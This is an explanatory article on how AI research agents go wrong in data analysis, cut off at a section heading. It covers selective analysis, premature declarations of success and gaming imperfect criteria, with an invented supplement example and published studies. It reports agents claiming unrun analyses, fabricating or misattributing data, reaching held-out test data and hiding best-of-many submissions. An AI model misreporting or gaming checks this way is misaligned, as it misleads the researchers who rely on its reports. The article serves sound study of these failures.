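# How AI agents go wrong in scientific data analysis: selective analysis, premature claims of success and imperfect criteria

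## How an AI agent analyses a dataset, and three ways it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps. At each step it writes code or calls another tool, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. Software developers adopted agents early, to write and repair programs. Researchers in fields as different as neuroimaging, astronomy and economics now also give them datasets and let them do much of the work of a research assistant with statistical training, including writing a first draft of the findings.

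The model cannot do this alone. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes it, a language model takes in text, puts out text and stops. It can output a request to run a script, but other software has to run it. That software, called the harness, calls the model, carries out the tool calls, passes the output back and determines when the loop ends. It usually also holds the agent's memory, rules and checks. The same model can behave differently in another harness, so findings about one agent may not apply to another.

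Analyses of this kind can mislead even when the report looks sound. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, name three failures that agents may reproduce: selective analysis, premature declarations of success, and optimising imperfect criteria. Following a single analysis and counting the decisions helps show where these failures can occur.

### From question to report

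Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a supplement improves sleep. (The example and its numbers are invented.) She has survey records for 1,200 adults, 400 of whom take the supplement, and a separate file with 300 more people. She gives the question to an agent and leaves it to work unsupervised.

The agent has to choose which data to use. The survey ran in two years, and some respondents also wore a wrist tracker, so the agent can pool the years or pick one, and it can use the tracker data or ignore it. A reader of the finished report will see the name of the dataset and perhaps the year, but not which files the agent opened and decided not to use.

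Next, the agent decides which people to exclude. Shift workers sleep at odd hours, a few people claim to sleep two hours a night, and others left half the questionnaire blank. The agent could reasonably keep or drop any of these groups. The reader sees the final number of participants and perhaps the exclusion rule.

The agent also has to choose a numerical measure of sleep, such as hours slept, a quality rating from 0 to 10, or the minutes a person needs to fall asleep. It may count anyone who took a pill last month as a supplement user, or only people who take one daily. In its report, the agent tends to present the definition it chose as though there were no alternatives.

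Fitting a model means choosing a formula that relates sleep to supplement use while adjusting for other differences between people, such as age, income or coffee consumption. One complete set of choices (data, variables, exclusions, model, test) is called a specification, or an "analysis path" in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). Three measures of sleep, two definitions of use, four exclusion rules and five sets of adjustments give 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 120 specifications. A statistician could defend many of them, but the reader sees only one.

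The agent then reads its output. Suppose the first specification gives an estimate that supplement users sleep 4 minutes longer per night (95% confidence interval −5 to 13 minutes, p = 0.38).

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from the tested hypothesis (here, "no difference") if that hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. It is not the probability that the supplement is useless. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that one of the other assumptions is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. If somebody did, a small p-value may reflect only that selection.

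The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well under the model. If researchers repeatedly computed such intervals in valid studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This long-run rate is not the probability that the particular interval from −5 to 13 contains the true effect. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that a high proportion of people still overstate how certain a given interval is.

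By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. A false positive is a significant result when no effect exists. If there is no effect, a single test planned in advance should give a false positive about 5% of the time.

Two real analyses show how much results can depend on the specification, and how easily people misread them. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that higher vitamin D is associated with less depression and the other to find no link, and they restricted both to defensible choices. For every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, the first agent reported a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023, p = 0.0006). The second agent's estimate, converted to the same unit, was 0.005 points higher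 (−0.050 to 0.060, p = 0.855). The headline conclusions conflict, as Fa and Culjak say, but the second interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis is too imprecise to contradict the first. Because both agents were told what to find, the example shows what results can be obtained from the data but doesn't show what agents do unprompted.

After getting p = 0.38 in the supplement example, the agent can stop and report no clear difference, or it can change something and run the analysis again. The report may contain no record of this decision.

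The researcher's separate file of 300 people is a precaution against it. Held-out data are kept out of model building and used only to test the result. If a pattern from the 1,200 reappears in the 300, the agent cannot have produced it by tailoring the model to those 300 people. The precaution works only while the agent has no access to the held-out data. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research system whose models they scored on withheld test sets. They found that the system had at one point gained access to test data while it was still developing a model. They restored an earlier state, tightened the closed environment in which the code ran, and repeated the affected work.

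Last, the agent writes a report with a result, a table and a reason for each choice. The reasons usually sound good, but the reader normally lacks the execution log, which records what the agent ran, in what order and with what output. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the words transcript, trace and trajectory for this record.) Queen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a final report alone which negative results redirected the work, or whether a late claim rests on an early mistake. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a diagnosis of agent runs on 100 research tasks, gives the example of circular validation on synthetic data. The final report contained no sign of it, but the investigators could detect it because they had the log, the agent's files and the sealed correct answers.

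### The three failures

The same agent can go wrong on the supplement question in three ways.

In one run, after getting p = 0.38, the agent tries other measures of sleep, exclusions and age groups, forty specifications in all. In one, limited to women over 50 who do not work shifts, supplement users fall asleep 6 minutes sooner (95% interval 1 to 11 minutes, p = 0.03). The agent reports that one, with a plausible reason for studying older women. This is selective analysis, which means exploring or reporting specifications according to the results they give. Every line of the reported analysis may be correct. But if the supplement does nothing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of k tests is significant is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 64% for twenty tests and 87% for forty. Specifications on one dataset overlap, so the true chance is lower, though it can still be far above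 5%.

In another run, the agent is told to fit one model to all 1,200 people and then test it on the 300 held-out people. It tries its script on the first 50 rows to check the code, and the code works. The agent then writes that an analysis of 1,200 adults supports the supplement and that held-out data confirm the finding, although it did neither the full run nor the test. This is a premature declaration of success, which means stating that work is complete, or that a hypothesis is supported, before the required work or evidence exists. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked". The booking has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

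Research agents appear to do this often. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on open scientific problems. A single language model checked the papers' integrity and failed 114 of the 135, most often because they claimed work that never happened or gave numbers that contradicted the record. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second model grade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many, so the exact count is less reliable than the general pattern.

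In a third run, the researcher asks for the best possible model of sleep quality and gives the agent a score to raise, the share of the variation in sleep quality that the model accounts for. The agent adds the survey item "feels rested in the morning", and the score jumps from 8% to 55%. It reports that its model, which includes the supplement, explains sleep very well. But feeling rested is nearly the same thing as sleeping well, so the score would have jumped whether or not the supplement had any effect. The agent has optimised an imperfect criterion, which is a score or pass rule that can be satisfied without answering the scientific question.

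These failures can occur together. Suppose the only criterion for success is p below 0.05. An agent that keeps trying specifications until one passes is analysing selectively and exploiting an imperfect criterion, and if it then writes that the supplement works, it has also claimed success too early. The failures are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. A full list of the specifications tried exposes selective analysis, and a rerun exposes missing work, but neither fixes a badly chosen criterion.

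### Bugs, fraud and intent

A coding error is a mismatch between what the code does and what its writer intended, such as a faulty merge that attaches one person's tracker data to another's survey answers. Each of the three runs can go wrong without one. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover known scientific findings, makes a similar distinction in its list of error types. "Unsound implementation" covers bugs and missing processing steps, while "laziness" means running an experiment on very few samples and "premature termination" means writing the scripts but never running the experiment.

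It is not always clear whether an error is a bug or a bad criterion. In one brain-imaging study that Chen and colleagues report, for example, a coding agent was testing a hypothesis about the direction of a difference. It counted every specification with p below 0.05 as support, even when the difference went the other way. Automated review missed the error, and a human found it by inspecting the code and the results.

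Fraud is harder to establish, since it requires an intention to deceive, but some agent behaviour looks like fabrication. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested two research systems, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, both seemingly made up datasets at times, ran the analysis on those, and named the original dataset in the report. Inventing numbers may be less common than misattributing real ones, though. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims by hand in 18 papers from *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's own files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run than the one the paper named.

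An execution log can show that an agent ran forty specifications and reported one, but not why. Many logs include the model's written reasoning, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such reasoning did not reflect the process that produced the answer. They also describe a case study, Owen's *InnovationEval* (2026), in which agents submitted the best of many near-identical runs and barely disclosed it, although passages in their transcripts showed awareness of the practice. Such a passage would be close to a confession in a human researcher's email, but it is weaker evidence in the transcript of an agent, whose stated reasons may not be the ones that drove its behaviour.

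### Human precedents, and what agents change

Human researchers made these mistakes before AI agents did. Statisticians and social scientists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices an analyst could reasonably make in more than one way. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that undisclosed flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data raises the rate of false positives far above the nominal 5%. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), they recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping outcome measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. They wrote that everyone knew this was wrong, but "wrong the way it is wrong to jaywalk". Miao and colleagues distinguish deliberate "p-hacking" from the unconscious kind, in which an analyst acting in good faith makes one reasonable choice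 after another with the results in view. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, concludes that agents working without oversight inherit these failures and amplify them.

The amplification comes mostly from price and speed. Fa and Culjak observe that human time and expertise used to limit how many analyses anyone could run. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, each agent fitted 100 specifications and chose one to report, in about 15 minutes and for less than two dollars. The experimenters had told the agents to fit 100, so the result shows how cheap the search has become but is little evidence of how readily an agent would start one. Fa and Culjak argue that if an agent can produce an analysis for almost nothing, it can also try to refute that analysis for almost nothing, so researchers have less excuse for not trying.

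Agents also make a complete record possible. Human analysts rarely write down every model they fit and discard, whereas a harness can save each script and its output automatically. Miao and colleagues used such logs to trace selection that was not visible in the final reports. But developers often do not share this record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a survey by Ding and others (2026), which found that released systems seldom provide the traces and intermediate outputs needed to check a result. Even when available, the record is long. Queen and colleagues describe millions of lines of logs and code, far more than a scientist can read before each decision.

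## What makes an analytic result a defensible scientific claim

A result is what comes out of an analysis, such as an estimate with its interval and p-value. A claim is a statement about the world, with its conditions and scope, that someone bases on the result. An agent can go from the result "in this model, supplement users slept 4 minutes longer" to the claim "the supplement improves sleep" within a sentence.

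Chen and colleagues accept an analytic output as a defensible claim only after someone has weighed the alternatives and limited the claim to what the evidence supports. The failures described above suggest three more conditions, and a result that meets only four of the five can still mislead. The analyst must also have done the work as described, used a statistic that fits the question, and disclosed the search that produced the result.

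### Five conditions

A trial of care for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had a sound design and outcome measure, and nobody lied, but its conclusion was backwards because the researchers had not done the work as they described it. A team led from Johns Hopkins University randomly assigned 240 patients to usual care or to a three-month programme run by specially trained nurses. In 2018 they reported that the programme reduced hospital and emergency visits. FlowingData's *Study retracted after finding a mistaken recoding of the data* (2019) quotes the retraction notice, according to which someone had reversed the groups while recoding them from "1, 2" to "0, 1". The analyst's test programs missed the error because their output did not label the groups. AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* reports that, in the corrected analysis,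 patients in the programme averaged 1.40 visits over six months, compared with 0.72 for patients in usual care.

A correct calculation can also answer the wrong question. In 2019 a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* reported that asthma patients who received antibiotics stayed in hospital a day longer than similar patients who did not. The study counted patients as treated only if they had received antibiotics for at least two days. Patients who went home after one day could not qualify, so the shortest stays were concentrated in the comparison group, and treated patients would tend to have longer stays even if the drugs did nothing. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. The journal retracted the paper after a reader raised the problem (Retraction Watch, *‘Immortal time bias’ fells JAMA journal asthma paper*, 2021).

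The same mismatch can arise when researchers choose an AI method by its accuracy. *When Does AI for PDEs Yield Scientific Evidence?* (2026) examines AI systems that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or pressure change over space and time. In two extended benchmarks, the most accurate methods did not always best support a specified claim. For instance, a simulation could be very accurate on average and still miss the peak temperature on which a safety claim depends. Two benchmarks are too few to show how common this is. An expert in the field also still has to specify the claim and the standard of evidence.

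Failing to weigh alternatives is easier to overlook, because the analyst may have done nothing improper. In the invented supplement study, suppose the researcher commits in advance to one specification, which measures hours slept and excludes shift workers. She finds that supplement users sleep 12 minutes longer (95% interval 3 to 21 minutes, p = 0.01). She runs no other analysis and reports this result. But if including shift workers would have cut the estimate to 2 minutes, her result depends on an exclusion that nobody examined. The difference in sleep may also have another cause, such as supplement users drinking less coffee.

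Disclosing the search matters even when each analyst is honest, because a search can be spread over many teams. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and researchers can download its data automatically. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that each linked one factor in the survey to a health condition. Of these, 28 were about depression, and all 28 reported a significant association. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as a single search and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is meant to limit the expected share of false positives among the findings that remain significant. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by 28 × (1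 + 1/2 + … + 1/28), or about 110, and divides by its rank. The paper on vitamin D in the blood had p = 0.032, the 23rd smallest value, so its corrected value is 0.032 × 110 / 23, or about 0.153. After the correction, 13 of the 28 associations were still significant.

Suchak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how many hypotheses to count in such a correction. Their count of 28 leaves out every unpublished test. The choice of survey years raises a similar doubt. Of 14 papers on one marker of inflammation, 10 used only part of the available data. Two of the 14 linked the marker to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. Either choice may have an innocent reason, but readers can't tell unless the researchers explain it.

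*Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a result by Zhao and others that a record written only by the party under audit cannot show that nothing was left out. This is a reason to have the harness log an agent's analyses instead of asking the agent what it ran.

The last condition is that a claim is worded no more broadly than the evidence supports. *Effect of Long-term Vitamin D3 Supplementation vs Placebo on Risk of Depression* (2020) reports a randomised trial, VITAL-DEP, in which 18,353 US adults aged 50 or older took 2,000 international units of vitamin D a day or a placebo for a median of 5.3 years. Changes in mood differed between the groups by 0.01 points (95% interval −0.04 to 0.05) on a 24-point scale, where the smallest important difference was 0.5. This is strong evidence that the supplement made no important difference to mood in older adults who did not have clinically relevant symptoms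 at the start. A later review, *Is There Proof of Extraskeletal Benefits From Vitamin D Supplementation*, says that the finding "indicates that vitamin D does not prevent depression", with no age limit, although nobody under 50 took part in the trial.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) uses the term "claim drift" for moving from a supported claim to a stronger, unsupported one. Li proposes printing the unsupported claim next to the supported one. A report on VITAL-DEP would then say that the trial found no benefit in adults over 50 and did not establish the same for younger people. If the evidence falls short, the analyst can collect more, weaken the claim or narrow its scope. To limit claim drift, some research tools label claims with terms such as "qualified" or "blocked". The proposal is conceptual, and Li reports no experiment on whether it makes reports more accurate.

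### Why more analysis may not help

Letting agents try, fail and try again has worked well in software development, but Fa and Culjak argue that this success does not carry over to data analysis. A coding agent can check each candidate program against a specification, a set of tests and feedback from users. A program that fails is wrong, so the agent discards it and has fewer candidates left.

An agent with a fixed dataset can also iterate quickly over exclusions, models and statistical tests. But a regression still returns an estimate when its conclusion is false, and the agent can find a plausible explanation for most estimates. The 120 specifications in the supplement study could leave the researcher with more explanations than she had at the start. Fa and Culjak warn that agents may then present statistical support found afterwards as if it were equivalent to passing a software test.

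They overstate the contrast. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and the COPD team's programs ran and produced results with the groups reversed. Still, a programmer can usually write another test and get an answer in seconds, whereas the researcher can't learn by recomputing whether people would sleep longer if she gave them the supplement.

Fa and Culjak draw on the philosophy of science and statistics. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must face tests that could prove it wrong, so a compelling story is weak support. The statistician Ronald Fisher held that no isolated experiment, however significant, is enough to demonstrate a natural phenomenon, and that a finding becomes credible through repeated success. Fa and Culjak also draw on Judea Pearl's work on causation to argue that causal conclusions depend on assumptions about how the data arose, which cannot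 be tested with the same observational correlations.

From this, Fa and Culjak derive a "falsification-first" standard for claims that rest on agents' analyses without an experiment. Each result should come with evidence of a serious attempt to refute it. The agent that produced the analysis should also propose rival explanations and run checks that would overturn the conclusion if it came from confounding (a third factor that affects both things compared), biased selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice. Journals would require a runnable analysis package, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, an agent system that runs successive falsification tests on existing databases, as evidence that part of this is already feasible. They would treat an agent's output as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

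### The vitamin D example, in one unit

The vitamin D demonstration is a good case for applying the five conditions. Both agents used the NHANES data for 2017–2018, but agent A was told to find a link with depression and agent B was told to find none. Fa and Culjak report agent A's estimate per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood and agent B's per 1 nmol/L, so agent B's figures must be multiplied by ten to be comparable. The appendix also shows that the two prompts prescribed different analyses.

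| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Survey weights and design | Used | Left out of the main model |
| Adjustments | Age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, body mass index, smoking; season if available | Age and sex, optionally ethnicity |
| Sample | Adults with the needed measurements | A further restricted group, such as adults with complete income and education data |
| Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L | −0.045 | +0.005 |
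| 95% interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Agent B's interval contains agent A's estimate, so the two estimates are compatible even though the verdicts differ. Judging from the widths of the intervals, the standard errors (typical chance errors) are about 0.011 for agent A and 0.028 for agent B. If the two samples were independent, the gap of 0.050 between the estimates would have a standard error of about 0.030 and a p-value of about 0.10. But both agents used the same survey, so a proper test would have to compare the two models on the same respondents.

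The size of the effect matters too. Agent A estimates that a difference of 100 nmol/L would correspond to 0.45 points on a 27-point scale, slightly less than the half point that VITAL-DEP treated as important on a closely related scale. Agent B's interval for the same difference runs from −0.5 to +0.6. Agent B therefore cannot rule out a benefit of that size, and an unqualified claim of "no association" would fail the condition on wording.

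Fa and Culjak conclude that "small but defensible analytic choices" can be enough to produce conflicting conclusions. But the prompt supplied most of agent B's specification, so agent B did not find it by searching. The weights, adjustments and sample all changed at once, so nobody can tell which of them changed the estimate. The prompt also worded agent B's hypothesis as vitamin D being "not associated with higher depressive symptom burden", which agent A's result would also satisfy.

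Human work on the same survey years has its own wording problem. Jacqueline Vernarelli and Kayla Champagne analysed 4,641 adults from the 2017–2018 NHANES survey, and Healio reported the work under the headline *Higher vitamin D levels linked to improved mental health* (2024). NHANES recruits new participants for each survey, so its data can show that people with more vitamin D report fewer symptoms, but not that anyone improved.

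### Ruling out explanations without a new experiment

Fa and Culjak overstate when they call experiments the only way to narrow down explanations. Held-out data can also rule some out. In the supplement study, checking the result against the 300 people set aside would expose a chance pattern, but not a bias that runs through the whole survey, because those people came from the same survey.

A negative control, a comparison in which the supposed cause cannot have had any effect, can catch some of those biases. For example, if people who now take the supplement already slept longer in the year before they started, something else accounts for at least part of the difference. An independent dataset also helps, because a spurious pattern is less likely to appear in two datasets that different people collected with different methods.

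Researchers have also used existing data to investigate the causal question about vitamin D. Mendelian randomisation compares people who carry different variants of genes that affect vitamin D levels. People inherit these variants more or less at random, so carriers and non-carriers should be similar in wealth, exercise and other factors that distort ordinary comparisons. *Is There Proof of Extraskeletal Benefits From Vitamin D Supplementation* notes that one such study, like VITAL-DEP, found no protection against depression.

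Fa and Culjak's own standard relies on checks of this kind, so the disagreement is partly about wording. Each check rules out some explanations but not others, and Mendelian randomisation also relies on assumptions, for example that the variants affect mood only through vitamin D. A randomised experiment rules out more explanations at once, so it is the better test when it is feasible. Astronomers cannot run randomised experiments on stars, however, and a rule that called every unconfirmed analysis a hypothesis would apply that label to almost all their results.

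Experiments can also disagree. *The effect of vitamin D supplementation on depression*, a meta-analysis of 31 trials, found that each additional 1,000 units a day reduced symptoms by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.43). The reduction was larger, 0.57, among people with a history of depression. But results varied widely between trials, and the meta-analysis attributes 98% of that variation to real differences between the trials rather than chance, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to the effect in any particular group. VITAL-DEP's null result and a benefit for people who are already depressed could both be true.

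### When the agent can take the measurements

Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be short-lived because agents will gain control of automated laboratories and run the decisive experiments themselves. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, give a reason for caution. They rebuilt 37 tasks from real condensed-matter physics experiments as virtual instruments that replay recorded data. In one task, the agent must sweep a current through a sample at several temperatures, fit curves to the voltages and find the temperature at which the sample becomes superconducting. Ten agent configurations each attempted every task five times, for 1,850 runs.

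Cai and colleagues scored measurement (finding the instruments, setting up a sweep, acquiring the data and basic plotting) separately from analysis (choosing the right formula, extracting a quantity and reasoning about the physics). The agents met 70 to 83% of the measurement criteria but only 28 to 46% of the analysis criteria. Errors in quantitative analysis accounted for about 36% of the missing elements, and mistakes in operating the instruments for about 1.5%.

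Some of the gap comes from having to do both the measuring and the analysis in one session. When Cai and colleagues gave nine of the configurations clean reference data and removed the measuring, analysis scores rose by 26 percentage points on average, about two thirds of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 46% to 79%. Because the change removed both the long session and any faulty data, we cannot tell which lowered scores more. The grading procedure also differed slightly.

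The virtual instruments leave out drift and other problems of real hardware, so the measurement scores may be too high. Language models graded the runs, although a second grader largely agreed with the first on a sample of 207. Newer models may also do better. Still, these agents often inferred the wrong physics from their measurements, even though they could take new ones at any time.

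## Selective analysis: running many analyses and reporting one

An agent with a fixed dataset can reanalyse it for a cent or two each time. If it keeps trying analyses until a result looks good and then reports only that result, the reported p-value no longer has its usual meaning.

### How false positives accumulate

If the sleep supplement does nothing, a single test planned in advance has a 95% chance of not being significant. For two independent tests, the chance that neither is significant is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and for k tests it is 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 64% for 20 tests and 99% for 100.

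Specifications fitted to one dataset are rarely independent, however. If the supplement users in the sample happen to be good sleepers, that chance difference will affect nearly every specification. The average is still five false positives per 100 tests, but related tests tend to be significant together, so most datasets produce no false positives and a few produce many. If the datasets with at least one false positive had 20 each on average, they would make up a quarter of all datasets, because 0.25 × 20 = 5, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 25%.

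The table shows the chance of at least one false positive for different correlations between the tests, where 0 means the tests are unrelated and 1 means they always give the same result. The calculation assumes normally distributed test statistics with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between tests | 20 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 78% |
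| 0.9 | 16% | 22% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

The results of different analyses are correlated to varying degrees. Dropping income from the adjustments may hardly move the estimate, while changing the outcome from hours slept to minutes needed to fall asleep, or the sample from all adults to women over 50, is close to running a new test. A search across outcomes and subgroups is therefore more likely to produce a false positive than an equally long search across adjustments. Selection also exaggerates effect sizes, because a specification is more likely to be selected if chance has pushed its estimate up.

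### Exploring and reporting

An agent can let its results influence which specification it fits next and which of the fitted specifications it reports.

Suppose the first estimate suggests that the supplement makes sleep worse. An agent that expects a benefit may suspect that coffee is distorting the comparison and add coffee to the model. That step is reasonable, but the agent might never have thought of coffee if the first estimate had been favourable. After ten such steps, the specifications it has fitted tend to show a benefit, and even an average of all of them would be biased. An agent that selects only at the reporting stage may try specifications without favouring either direction, but it then picks the one with the most favourable result.

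A full list of the specifications an agent tried helps readers detect selective reporting, because they can see where the reported result ranks among the others. It helps less with selective exploration, because it omits the specifications that the agent never had a reason to try.

### Opposing beliefs, same data

Miao and colleagues measured both kinds of selection by giving agents opposing beliefs. They chose four questions on which human researchers have disagreed. Two were whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state (surveys of about 152,000 people between 1985 and 2016) and whether coffee affects health (NHANES data). The other two were whether social media affects teenagers' mental health (a survey of about 51,000 US high school students) and whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index (5,912 participants in a public study of gut microbes).

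A persona is a short description in an agent's instructions of who the agent is supposed to be. For immigration and coffee, one persona held that the effect was good and the other that it was bad. For social media and gut bacteria, one persona believed in an effect and the other was sceptical. Every persona ended with the same request to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result. Twenty agents worked under each persona, for a total of 160 runs. All used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

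Each agent went through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten specifications, read the results and planned the next ten. At the end it chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. A run cost about $1.68.

For immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with people, because many research teams had already analysed the same surveys. Of those teams, 42 had a known stance on immigration. Each estimate gives the change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of support. The gap between agents with opposing personas was 0.020, about 72% of the human gap. Both gaps are large compared with the median estimate across the thousands of specifications the agents produced, which was −0.0017.

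The agents diverged far more in statistical significance than the human teams did. A Z statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. The opposing groups of agents differed by 5.7 in Z, whereas the human teams differed by 0.6.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The opposing personas still reported opposing results, with a gap of 0.008. The gap on the real data must come from the agents' choices too, because both groups had the same data. The shuffled test also shows that agents can find support for either belief when the data contain no real connection.

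Agents with opposing personas also reached different results on the other three questions. On immigration, their results still differed when Miao and colleagues switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when they specified in advance what quantity every agent had to estimate.

The logs show that the personas gave nearly identical results on all four questions in the first round. The gap between them grew over the following rounds as the agents explored, and the choice of a final specification widened it further. Both steps contributed substantially on every question.

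In one example of selective exploration, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent both ran simple regressions in which more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent noted that differences between countries probably distorted the estimates, and planned to adjust for country and survey year. The bias lies in why the agent considered the adjustment. Many statisticians would make it, so a reader who saw only the pro-immigration agent's final model would find nothing wrong.

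Agents also more often used measures that suited their persona. Estimates tended to be positive in specifications based on the flow of new immigrants and negative in those based on the number already living in a country. The odds that a specification used a flow measure were about 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

The protocol made some of this selective reporting unavoidable. Miao and colleagues required the 100 specifications, told the agents to vary outcomes, samples and adjustments, and accepted only one main finding. An agent could have picked a typical specification, but it could not submit the whole range as its answer. The experiment therefore shows only how agents with a stated belief search and select when told to search.

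Miao and colleagues slightly understate their intervention when they describe it as only a belief. The personas also included instructions to approach the analysis from the agent's own perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible. The instructions for each of the ten rounds began with a reminder of that perspective.

### What reviewers noticed

The reported gaps come only from analyses that passed a review. First, one AI agent checked each final script and, where necessary, repaired the way it calculated uncertainty. Another, a Codex agent with the model GPT-5.4, then read a summary of each final specification, about as detailed as in a published paper, and judged whether the analysis contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. After any repairs, 137 of the 160 analyses (86%) passed, and the pass rates of opposing personas did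 not differ significantly.

Miao and colleagues also recruited reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, who did not know that AI agents had produced the analyses. Three reviewers judged each of 40 analyses. Thirty-one (78%) got a pass from at least two reviewers, but individual reviewers passed only 69% on average.

The reviewers often disagreed about which analyses were faulty. On a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, the human reviewers scored 0.30. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%, and scored 0.52. When most verdicts are "pass", reviewers can agree often by chance. Two reviewers who each passed three quarters of the analyses at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

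Miao and colleagues conclude from the review that the opposing results came from sound analyses. Because the reviewers agreed only weakly, a safer conclusion is that most of the analyses had no fault that a majority of experts could spot in a summary. Even a perfect reviewer of summaries would have missed the selection, because a summary of one specification omits the other 99. Selection can be detected only by comparing the reported result with the rest of the search, which specification curves and Miao and colleagues' own "m-value" are designed to do.

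### Many agents, one analysis each

Nobody has to order a search of 100 models to get conflicting results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave each agent a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and asked for one complete analysis. They used three datasets:

- Records of football referees, to test whether they give more red cards to players with darker skin. In an earlier study, 29 human teams had analysed these records, and 20 of them found significant evidence of bias.
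- A randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how AI assistance affects the time programmers need for a task.
- US election surveys, to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to the ideology they profess.

Bertran and colleagues tested every combination of these datasets, four language models and five personas, for 4,946 runs in all. One persona was neutral, one considered the hypothesis implausible and one was already convinced of it. The other two were told to search for supporting evidence, and the stronger version was told to maximise support by any means and not to disclose this aim.

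Agents given the same data and hypothesis often reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. In the election surveys, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among the runs that passed an audit. Much of the spread came from ordinary choices, such as the number of adjustments, the type of regression and whether to pool the election years.

Giving the agents a prior belief changed their verdicts only modestly, while instructing them to search for support changed the verdicts much more. Between the sceptical persona and the one with the strongest instructions, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and by 66 on the programming trial. The programming trial was the easiest to steer even though it was randomised. Random assignment removes confounding, but the agents still had to decide how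 to handle recorded times of zero and differences between programmers.

An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output, and passed 67% of them. It excluded 21 to 23% of the runs under the neutral, sceptical and convinced personas, compared with 53 and 57% under the two personas told to search for support. It also flagged specification searches and overclaiming far more often under those two. Excluding the failed runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them. Reviewers who have the transcript can evidently detect some selection that Miao and colleagues' reviewers could not see, although Bertran and colleagues say that how best to evaluate such auditors is an open question.

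Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents the documented specification of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so in this case the decisions the team had left undocumented made little difference.

In the finance study *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund. The agents measured the same concept in substantially different ways, and their results varied accordingly. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI models repeat an experiment once run with 164 human teams, and the models' results were distributed differently from the teams'.

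This spread lets a researcher select a result by running an agent ten times, keeping the most convenient report and deleting the others. Each log would show only one honest analysis, so the record has to cover all the runs, including the deleted ones.

### Wrong choices without a motive

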